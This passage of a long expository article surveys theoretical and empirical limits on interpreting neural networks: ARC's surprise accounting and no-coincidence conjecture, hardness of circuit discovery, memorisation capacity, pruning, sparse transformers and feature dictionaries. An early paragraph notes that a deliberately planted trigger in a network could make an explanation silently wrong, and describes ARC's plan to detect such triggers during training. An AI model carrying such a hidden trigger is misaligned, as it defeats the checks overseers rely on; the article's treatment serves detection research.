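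A heuristic explanation likewise treats the parts of a network as unrelated except where someone has pointed out a relationship, and gives a best estimate on that basis. The estimate changes if someone finds another relationship. ARC produced such an explanation for the models that find a maximum. It followed the proof that tests lists with at most three values, but estimated the error terms instead of bounding them. The resulting estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds were.

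However, the estimate comes with no guarantee. If a network contains a relationship nobody has noticed, such as a deliberately planted trigger, the explanation may be wrong without any sign of it. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make its conclusions robust, and plans to run that search during training, when a hidden trigger would have to form.

ARC scores an explanation by its total surprise in bits, which is the surprise of every feature the explanation takes as given plus the surprise that remains. ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs and two halves joined by an OR gate. Each half has seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them. The circuit looks random, but it outputs 1 for all 256 input combinations.

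Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could be 0 or 1, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, and an OR of two random bits is 1 three quarters of the time. Knowing this reduces the surprise to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, per output. The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a matching pattern, and wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. One half is therefore the exact negation of the other. Since one of them is always 1, the final OR always outputs 1, which explains the behaviour completely.

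| What the explanation takes note of | Bits for the explanation | Bits of remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the exchange of AND and OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third line shows a weakness of searching step by step. Noting the NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves hardly more than that, and it becomes useful only after the next discovery. A search that required a clear improvement at each step might stop at 107 bits.

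Under this method, ARC accepts a lookup table as a good explanation if the network has memorised facts that follow no rule and no other explanation has a lower total. So far the method has worked only on very small networks.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) programme depends on the belief that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has informally proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture, which Eric Neyman put forward in 2025.

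The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros leads to an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that

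- for every C with property P, there is some π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V accepts;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no π for which V accepts.

Property P is the outrageous coincidence. For n = 10 the circuit has 30 bits, and 2²⁰ of its inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of its inputs, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. There would be about 1,024 such cases on average, and the chance of none would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that simply flips every bit has property P for an obvious reason. According to the conjecture, there is always a reason, and it can be written in a form that V can check.

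An earlier version used ordinary circuits that always output 1. It failed because V could just try a few inputs, without any advice. Sampling doesn't help with property P. For large n, even a typical circuit has so few inputs violating P that random tests would almost never find one.

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is as hard as any problem in coNP. Given an ordinary circuit D on n bits, we can build a reversible circuit on three blocks x, y and z of n bits each that changes nothing if D(x) = 1 and flips all the bits of z if D(x) = 0. An input with z = 0 then gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P if and only if D never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote gives the opposite condition, a slip that does not affect the conclusion.) So if V had to reject every circuit without property P, and not just 99% of random ones, the conjecture would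 be equivalent to NP = coNP.

If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, because V could then recognise property P exactly, and hardly any random circuit has it. Refuting the conjecture outright would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP, which nobody has done. A proof of the conjecture seems no closer. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because it is hard to see how to rule out a circuit that has the property purely by chance. A later post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, shows that with a plausible further assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

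Even if the conjecture holds, the explanation may be longer than the network. A polynomial bound permits a length of |C|², where |C| is the size of the circuit. For a circuit of a trillion gates, that is 10²⁴ bits. ARC believes that |C| times some power of log |C| is probably enough, but even one factor of log₂ |C| gives about 40 trillion bits for the same circuit. The conjecture would still guarantee an explanation that takes far less computation to check than exhaustive testing, but a person might not understand it. ARC wants explanations that a computer can use, for example to estimate the risk of rare failures.

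### Finding the smallest interpretability circuit

An explanation can exist and still be impossible to find in practice. The hidden key of a pseudorandom function is one example, but it is designed to resist discovery, and someone who has a network's weights might hope for an easier task. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how hard it is to find a small interpretability circuit in a feedforward network when all the weights are known. Barceló and colleagues had earlier set up a similar framework for questions about inputs, such as finding a small sufficient reason for a decision.

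Given a network, one input and a number u, the basic problem is to find at most u neurons that produce the network's output on that input when all the other neurons are removed. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this is NP-complete by showing that a fast way to solve it would also give a fast way to find cliques. A clique is a set of points in a graph where every two are joined by an edge, and deciding whether a graph has a clique of k points is a classic NP-complete problem.

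The network built from the graph has one input neuron, one neuron for each point, one for each edge, and one output neuron. The input switches on all the point neurons. An edge neuron is active only if both its point neurons are active, and the output is 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons are active. For k = 4, the question is whether 12 neurons can produce the output 1. Two of these are the input and output neurons, and at least six must be edge neurons, so at most four are left for points. Four points can have six edges between them only if every pair shares one. A suitable set of 12 neurons therefore exists exactly when the graph contains a clique of four points.

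This network has only four layers, and all its connections have weight 0 or 1, so neither shallowness nor simple weights make the search easy. An algorithm whose running time is exponential only in the size of the circuit sought, and polynomial in the size of the network, would also help, since the circuits of interest are small. The class FPT contains the problems with algorithms of this type, and the proof rules one out here unless FPT equals a larger class called W[1], which most complexity theorists doubt. No polynomial-time algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the smallest size unless P = NP.

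If the circuit has to match the network on every input instead of just one, the problem moves up to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which is probably harder still. Solving it requires finding a set of neurons and confirming that no input makes the circuit and the network differ. This may help explain why circuits that look faithful on a test set are often wrong on other inputs.

Some weaker questions are easy. One can quickly find all the neurons that are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another, or a circuit that reproduces the output on a given input and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. To find such a circuit, one considers removing the neurons one after another in a fixed order. The full network reproduces the output and the empty one doesn't, so at least one removal must stop the network from reproducing it. A binary search finds such a removal in about 20 tests for a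 million neurons. The circuit just before that removal needs the neuron about to be removed, but it may also contain any number of neurons that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods, which remove components one at a time as long as the behaviour survives, are well suited to finding circuits of this weaker kind.

These results describe the worst case, and the proofs use networks built to encode hard puzzles. A trained network's internal structure could make the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, because existing methods often disagree with one another and return unfaithful circuits, but those failures may also reflect weaknesses in the methods. Because the problem for a single input is NP-complete, one can translate it into a logical formula and give it to a satisfiability solver, a program that often does well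 on practical problems even though the worst case is hard.

Even checking that one component is unnecessary can be hard. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) considers whether a system could make all the same decisions without one of its inputs. If a Boolean circuit computes the scores on which the decisions depend, the question is coNP-complete, even when only two actions are possible. One pair of cases can show that the input is needed, but showing that it isn't means covering every case.

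Simas also gives an example in which the check is feasible. A classifier of handwritten digits sees an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. An explanation that uses 11 of the blocks recovers every prediction on 510 distinct held-out images, but one that does so on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images needs 15. For each of the four extra blocks, there is a pair of images that differ only in that block and get different predictions. The classifier is a decision tree, so Simas could compare its leaves with one another instead of going through the images.

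### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

NP-hardness only makes polynomial-time algorithms unlikely. To argue that a problem takes truly exponential time, complexity theorists long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each an OR of three variables or their negations. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

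On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that this is false, and Anthropic followed with its own. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog of that name, OpenAI's algorithm handles n variables and m conditions in time

(n + m)^(O(1)) · 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n, which contradicts the hypothesis. The algorithm works for conditions of any fixed length, so a stronger version of the hypothesis is false too.

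Many running times that researchers derived from the hypothesis have lost their support. One example is the claim that finding a clique of k points among n takes time of order n^(ck) for some constant c > 0, so that trying all sets of k points is essentially the best one can do. Fortnow points out that such claims may still be true but need a new justification.

The hardness results for interpretability still hold after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Adolfi and colleagues assume only that P ≠ NP and that FPT ≠ W[1]. The refutation does not affect the first assumption. It removes one argument for the second, which the hypothesis implied, but nobody has refuted FPT ≠ W[1] itself. Barceló and colleagues and Simas classify problems as complete for coNP and similar classes, and these classifications do not depend on the hypothesis.

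A more precise claim would no longer have a basis. The translation from cliques turns a clique of k points into a circuit of about k²/2 neurons. Together with the hypothesis, this would have implied that finding a circuit of u neurons in a network of N neurons takes at least about N^(c√u) steps for some constant c > 0.

The new algorithm does not make circuits any easier to find in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in the algorithm's paper that the version with the stated running time tries every possibility unless the number of variables and conditions is at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹, a number with 39,457 digits. No input that large fits into a computer's memory. Even if the hidden constant in the exponent were 1, the exponent for a million variables would still be about 97% of n.

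Applying it to networks can also be much slower than trying every subset of N neurons, which takes about 2^N tests. The usual translation into a formula adds variables for the intermediate results of every multiplication, and a densely connected network can have on the order of N² multiplications. An algorithm slightly better than exponential in N² is much slower than one that is exponential in N.

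### Interpretability circuits with certificates

Researchers can already find circuits in small networks and prove some of their properties. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) use neural network verifiers, which are programs that prove statements about a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. They feed the same input to the full network and a candidate circuit, and use the verifier to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount anywhere in a small neighbourhood of the given images. Their search removes components one at a time and puts a component back if the proof fails without it.

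They compared this with the same search using tests on sampled inputs instead of proofs. The components were single neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and whole filters for CIFAR-10 (small photographs), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (images from a taxiing aircraft). Sizes and times in the table are averages per circuit.

| Data set | Sampled: circuits that held throughout the neighbourhood | Sampled: size | Sampled: time | Certified: size | Certified: time |
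|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits hold throughout the neighbourhood, because the method rejects any that don't. Most of the circuits found by sampling failed somewhere very close to the images used to find them. The certified circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. For MNIST, they have about three more neurons but took roughly 2,000 times as long to find.

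Hadad and colleagues made a similar comparison for the values that removed components take, which researchers commonly set to zero or to their average. When they allowed every combination of values that the network can produce in the neighbourhood, between a third and two thirds of the circuits found in the usual way remained faithful. All the certified circuits remained faithful, and each took about 12 minutes for MNIST and 90 minutes for CIFAR-10.

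They also distinguish several meanings of "smallest", using a toy network that has six components and two input bits, x₁ and x₂. The components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is exclusive or. The output is the exclusive or of all six, which equals x₂. The first three components form a faithful circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it. But removing the second and third together leaves the first, which is faithful alone. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore get stuck at a circuit three times larger than necessary.

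This cannot happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds for their certificates if the certificates cover both the inputs and the values of the removed components, and if the allowed combinations of values meet a certain condition. The search then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without making it unfaithful. A smaller circuit made of different components may still exist. To check, they look for small groups of components whose removal breaks the network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each such group, which gives a lower bound on its size. In some runs, the size of the circuit they found matched this bound, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

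These guarantees hold for small neighbourhoods of particular images, in networks of the size that verification competitions use. Current verifiers cannot handle the largest models, mainly because each proof takes too much computation.

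## How far trained networks can be compressed or simplified

Mathematicians chose most of the functions in the theorems above, or drew them at random. Finding out what networks learn in training takes experiments. Some experiments prove a minimum length for any explanation of a trained network. Others produce a shorter description of the network, which puts an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. Many do neither and show only what researchers can achieve with present methods.

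### Memorised data

A network that has memorised random data cannot have a very short explanation, because the explanation would have to contain the data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much random data a transformer can store. Each training sequence consisted of 64 tokens picked independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits and no pattern.

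A model that predicts data well can compress it, because a token it gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to store. The number of bits saved on the training data therefore measures memorisation. Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset for each model until the saving stopped growing. For models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the maximum was typically 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

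By the same argument as Suzuki and Wang's inequality, an exact explanation of a network that has memorised random data must almost always take at least about as many bits as the network saves. One network with 6.86 million parameters saved 25.1 million bits. Its weights take 110 million bits, so an exact explanation in any language can be at most about 4.4 times shorter than the weights.

Later studies found lower capacities. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) used random facts with the same form as "Paris, capital of, France". *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) used random strings of 100 bits, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the capacity of adapters, which are small sets of extra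 weights that developers add to a finished model.

| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens | 3.5–3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts | 2.04–2.19 for larger datasets |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | random tokens, in an adapter | 2.00 for one model |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | about 0.8 |
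| Nguyen and colleagues | random bit strings | 0.5–1 |

Part of the spread comes from differences in training. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that models store about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 after 100. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 repetitions and tuned many training settings. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, large datasets required much larger models. Part of the spread also comes from how studies count stored bits. Nguyen and colleagues counted all 100 bits of a string once a model predicted 90% of them correctly, although predictions with exactly 90% accuracy save only about 53 bits.

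In the largest experiment by Basareh and colleagues, the upper and lower bounds on the length of the shortest explanation are close. The data covered 16,640 entities and three relations, with one randomly chosen answer for each pair of entity and relation. These 49,920 facts take about 700,000 bits to list. The smallest transformer that learned them all had about 321,000 parameters, which take 5.1 million bits at 16 bits each. The list gives the same answer as the network to every question of this form and is about a seventh as long as the weights. By the argument above, almost no such network has an explanation much shorter than the list.

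All but 4,617 of those parameters are in the table that assigns a vector to each entity and relation. The other 4,617 can hold at most 74,000 bits, so nearly all the information must be in the table. Regular data needed less space. When every relation was symmetric, so that half the facts followed from the other half, a narrower transformer was enough for datasets of 360 facts or more.

### From capacity to content

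Morris and colleagues mention a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If random data filled that capacity, a complete explanation would fill 3,600 books of a million characters each. At 2 bits per parameter, the explanation would still fill 2,000 books.

A model trained on ordinary text, however, isn't full of random data. The capacity in this example is one bit for every 520 training tokens, far too little to store the text word for word. In experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity. With more data, they memorised less of each passage and learned more patterns that many passages share. The 28.8 billion bits are not a lower bound for this model, because an explanation might describe the shared patterns much more briefly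 than the weights do.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the space available for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count, because training discourages pure memorisation and structured knowledge takes up most of the capacity. Li (2026) estimates in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that storing the year an institution was founded takes about nine bits, since it could be any of about 500 years. Even one hundredth of the example model's capacity could hold 32 million such dates.

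Li also has evidence that facts are hard to compress in practice. A 2025 study proposed the "Densing Law", by which the number of parameters needed to reach a given benchmark score halves about every three and a half months. Li tested 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 factual questions, many of them obscure. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. Across 100 models with known release dates, the trend in accuracy over time for models of a given size was about a tenth of what the Densing Law would predict, and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

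Skills such as reasoning evidently had much shorter descriptions than the weights of the older models, while lists of facts probably did not. Li's results don't give a lower bound in bits, because they cover a sample of questions and because future training methods might store facts more efficiently.

### How a network looks up what it has stored

The method of looking up a fact can be simple even when the list of facts is long. Nguyen and colleagues separated the lookup method from the stored facts in a transformer with one attention layer followed by a feedforward network. They trained it on one set of random strings and then on another, and it forgot the first set. When they restored the old feedforward weights but kept the new attention weights, the model again predicted the first set better than chance. The feedforward network therefore stores much of what is specific to a set of strings,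 while the attention layer does a similar job for both sets.

Individual attention heads mostly attended to fixed positions in the string. A linear classifier using the attention layer's output could identify, with more than 80% accuracy, which of 1,000 new strings was the model's input. Its accuracy stayed well below 50% when it used the feedforward network's output instead.

Attention collects bits from fixed positions, which together identify the string, and the feedforward network uses them to look up the next bit. This short description of the mechanism would be the same for a thousand strings or a hundred thousand. It also fits another finding from the same paper, that a model that has memorised one set of strings learns the next set faster, since it can reuse the attention layer. After the switch to a new set, the largest model learned some strings from a single example.

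As with dates of birth, a complete explanation must also include the list, which takes up to 100 bits per string. The experiment gives a lower bound for the list, but for the mechanism it shows only what current methods can find. The split is also incomplete, because the hybrid model's accuracy was above chance but not fully restored.

### Smaller files

A compressed network is a runnable description, so its size is an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation with the same accuracy. Engineers compress networks by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and by pruning, which sets many weights to zero.

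*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites measurements by Allen-Zhu and Li of how quantisation affects stored facts. Models keep almost all of their 2 bits of knowledge per parameter at 8 bits per weight, but only about 0.7 at 4 bits. A model with 8 billion parameters would therefore keep nearly all its facts when stored in 64 billion bits, but lose about two thirds of them in 32 billion. Morris and colleagues note that models can remain useful with fewer than 2 bits per weight, but this depends on the use. Heavily quantised small models "still write rare words they can no longer define", according to the full title of *Saying, Not Knowing*.

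In *Sparse but not Simpler* (2026), Zhang removed 70% of the weights from a vision transformer that classifies photographs, then trained it a little further. Its accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 80.4%. With 16-bit weights, the pruned network takes about 36% as many bits as the original, rather than 30%, because the file also has to record which weights remain.

This is an upper bound for some classifier with 80.4% accuracy, not necessarily for the original function. Given only their accuracies, the two networks could disagree on anywhere from 3% to 36% of the photographs, depending on how much their errors overlap.

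Zhang also tested whether the pruned network was easier to understand. For each of 100 categories, Zhang searched for a small set of components that could recognise it. These circuits had about 2.5 times fewer connections in the pruned network, but they used a similar or larger share of its components. Individual neurons responded to as wide a mixture of categories as before pruning. Pruning did not consistently improve the features that Zhang extracted from the last layer or the maps of the important parts of each image.

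There is no reason to expect a shorter file to be more readable. A zipped book, for example, is shorter than the original but unreadable until it is unzipped. People find text and code easier to follow when there is some repetition and each part has a separate purpose. Compression removes repetition and may combine unrelated functions in the same component.

### Networks trained to be readable

Another option is to train a network whose parts are easier to understand from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's work on models whose weights are mostly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The researchers searched for the smallest interpretability circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks in Python code. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than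 those in dense models with the same general performance.

The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal from opening brackets over the text so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If this explanation is right, the average should become too small in a very long list, and the model should close too few brackets. The complete sparse model does make this error, and dense models of similar ability have the same weakness.

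Each of these circuits gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation of one task, at the accuracy the researchers required and on the kind of prompts they used. The circuits leave out most of what their components do. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation omits smaller contributions involving another 1,217.

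Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect the method to extend to the most capable models. As a possible way around this, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type then changed which mark the dense model was more likely to produce. They call these results preliminary.

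Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined a sparse model's weights one at a time to find out how much of the whole model has a short description. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program describing those places. To pass, a description had to work reliably on new text. Restoring the weight only in the places the description picked out also had to recover at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most a quarter.

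In the two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights had a description that passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in the two dense models. Sparse training helps, but most non-zero weights still have no passing description. The descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The percentages depend on how good a language model is at writing descriptions, so they measure what present methods achieve, and the other weights may still have short descriptions.

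Small circuits can also be misleading. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports a replication in which sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. But the same pruning method found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit had only about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun.

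In a further test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. The pruning data contained only pairs of opposite gender, so a circuit could also succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the other pronoun. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model chose the right pronoun in 81% of such cases. A search that rewards only small size and accuracy on a narrow task can therefore produce a readable explanation that doesn't describe how the full network works.

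### Feature dictionaries and attribution graphs

For existing dense models, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. The approximation error can matter a great deal. In 2024 OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's approximations, the model performed only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computation.

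Reducing the error doesn't guarantee that the features are meaningful. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* examined seven networks that process speech and other sound. Sparse features of one layer could account for up to 99.8% of the variation in the next, but this figure had a correlation of only 0.123 with how clearly the features corresponded to single categories.

Description length combines the size of the dictionary, the code for each activation and the remaining error in one score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish it from Kolmogorov complexity and from a count of an explanation's parts, which treats simple and complicated parts alike. They find that current interpretability methods often neglect simplicity.

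An autoencoder can give a short description of a network's activations without giving a short description of the network. The one Zhang trained on the last layer of the unpruned vision transformer has 24,576 features, with 128 active on average, and approximates vectors of 768 numbers. At 8 bits per number, a vector takes 6,144 bits. Listing the active features takes about 1,150 bits and their strengths another 1,024, so the code is about a third as long as the vector, not counting the bits needed to record the error. But the autoencoder's dictionary contains 18.9 million numbers. Dictionaries of this size for all 12 layers would contain 226 million, while the whole network has about 86 million weights. The dictionaries also don't include the rules by which features in one layer produce those in the next.

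Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, show how a model's features are connected on a single prompt. To build one, researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the model's feedforward networks with sparse features that can act on several later layers. The graph shows how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer. Separate nodes represent the part of the feedforward networks' output that the features fail to reproduce. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

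Gao and colleagues note that attribution graphs work on production models and for a variety of behaviours, but don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. The graphs are also hard to combine into a single account of the model, because the general connections between features are noisy. A likely cause, discussed in an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, is that features share a limited number of dimensions, so two features that never occur together can still have a large weight between them. Even with a perfect dictionary of features, a complete list of connections would include many that play no useful role.

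A transcoder may also get the mechanism wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested cross-layer transcoders on a toy model with a known circuit. The transcoder could replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of single steps, which gave the right outputs but hid the intermediate steps.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, look for one circuit per task instead of one per prompt. They record the features of models with up to 9 billion parameters and use linear regression to find a small number of earlier features that predict each later one. This takes much less computation than changing components one by one. Whatever the features or the linear formula miss goes into a remainder. None of this work on feature graphs provides an upper bound for a whole language model,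 because the graphs cover selected behaviours and leave an error. Their failures don't provide a lower bound either.

### Networks with a few hundred weights

ARC used its AlgZoo collection, whose largest network has 1,408 parameters, to test whether very small networks are easy to explain. The smallest network in its main case study has 10 parameters and decides which of two numbers is smaller. ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the network's output follows a simple linear formula, and checked the regions one by one. The resulting estimate of the error rate, about 1 in 13,000, was very close to the measured rate. The total surprise was about 40 bits, which ARC considers low enough for a full understanding. But the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so in a much deeper network the same method would produce an explanation far longer than the weights.

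The 432-parameter network that ARC failed to explain has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers in sequence. ARC could describe five of the neurons fairly well. One roughly tracks the largest number before the latest one, and others compute the largest number with a particular position left out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are densely connected, and ARC could not match them to anything in its own design.

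At 32 bits per weight, this network takes 13,824 bits, or less than two kilobytes, so the difficulty is not the lack of a short exact description. A short approximate explanation also exists, since "the position of the second-largest number" matches the network's output on 95.3% of inputs. An account of how the weights achieve that accuracy, and why they fail on the other 4.7%, is still missing. ARC's failure to find one shows the limits of present methods but does not prove that none exists.

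ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it on random inputs. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026), ARC researcher Jacob Hilton proposed the same standard as an intermediate goal for interpretability. He said that even networks with dozens to hundreds of parameters can be "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

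## Does it follow that complete interpretation is out of reach?

If researchers cannot explain a network with 432 parameters, they seem unlikely to explain one with a trillion. That is a fact about present methods, however, and methods improve. Circuit complexity and information theory suggest a more general argument, which would apply to any method:

1. A large model computes a function that has no description much shorter than the model itself, in any language people can read.
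2. A complete interpretation of the model would have to be a description of that function in such a language.
3. People cannot grasp a description as long as a large model.
4. Therefore nobody can attain a complete interpretation of a large model.

The conclusion follows from the premises if an interpretation counts as attained only when someone can grasp it. If the interpretation must be exact and one person must grasp all of it, complete interpretation is probably out of reach for large language models, if only because they store so many facts. Most researchers who want to understand whole models would accept less, and the argument that this is out of reach is much weaker.

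Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott give an informal version of the argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubt that anyone could distil the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, the model itself could probably be far simpler and more efficient. They quote a similar point from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians in images, the problem would have been solved long ago.

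But a terabyte is a billion times as long as a kilobyte, and an explanation could fall anywhere in between. One as long as a big book, about a megabyte, would be a million times shorter than a terabyte of weights. A short description also doesn't necessarily let a model run with less compute, since AlphaZero's training recipe is short but very slow. And smaller models have caught up with older, larger ones on skills such as reasoning, though apparently not on obscure facts.

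### Are learned functions like the hard ones?

Lower bounds on circuit size cannot establish the first premise, because each applies to only one explanation language. Counting arguments cannot establish it either, because they apply only to most functions, which may not include the model in question. To show that a particular model is incompressible, someone would have to show that it contains a great deal of information that follows no rule.

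Large language models probably store many arbitrary facts. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, the interpretability researcher guesses that many of the bits in GPT-4's weights are database entries and memorised sequences of two or three words. If arbitrary facts took up even a tenth of the estimated capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, a complete explanation would fill 360 books of a million characters each.

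Much less is known about everything else a model has learned, such as grammar and reasoning. Commenters on one of Bushnaq's posts discussed TinyStories, a family of small models that write simple children's stories. One commenter proposed rewriting such a model as Python code with lookup tables, and another guessed that an automatic translation would produce "tens to hundreds of megabytes of spaghetti". One TinyStories model has a single layer and 21 million parameters, which take up only 42 megabytes at 16 bits each, so the Python version might well be longer than the model. Nobody has built such a translator, but the guess shows that some people who work on these models expect them to be incompressible even at this size.

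A poor choice of vocabulary can also make a model look harder to describe than it is. Bushnaq imagines a language model that represents 1,000 animals in a space of only 50 dimensions, which correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. "Elephant" is a particular combination of these attributes. Some mechanisms use the animal, for instance to recall a fact about elephants. Others use an attribute, for instance to infer that a furry animal may be a problem for someone with allergies.

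Suppose a network represents 1,000 animals by 50 attributes, and that 10,000 of its mechanisms each read one animal while another 10,000 each read one attribute. If the nodes of a feature graph are animals, each mechanism that reads an attribute needs an edge from all 1,000 animals, and the graph has about 10 million edges. If the nodes are attributes, each mechanism that reads an animal needs 50 edges, and the total is 510,000. Connecting each mechanism directly to the animal or attribute it reads takes only 20,000 edges, plus one table of 50,000 numbers that defines the animals by their attributes.

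Putting all 1,050 features into one dictionary doesn't solve the problem. The animals and the attributes are two descriptions of the same activations, so the dictionary has to divide each activation between them, and every mechanism ends up with edges to both. Some commenters objected that such a model has no concept of an elephant, only of its attributes. Bushnaq replied that certain combinations of attributes still have their own mechanisms, and that these are very hard to recognise in a graph made only of attributes.

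Bushnaq therefore suggests first splitting the weights into simple mechanisms, then working out the features from what those mechanisms read and write. He and others developed a method for doing this. *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025) is an interview about the method with another of its developers. The paper that introduced it has "Minimizing Mechanistic Description Length" in its title.

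A model may also use concepts that people don't have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if it matters for the model's behaviour and nobody can translate it into human terms. Unfamiliar concepts alone do not make an explanation enormous, because each needs only one definition. If a model used 10,000 of them, each defined in a 3,000-character page, the glossary would be 30 megabytes, which is a lot to read but only about 0.003% of a terabyte. Alien concepts would make the whole model incompressible only if their definitions were about as long as the model.

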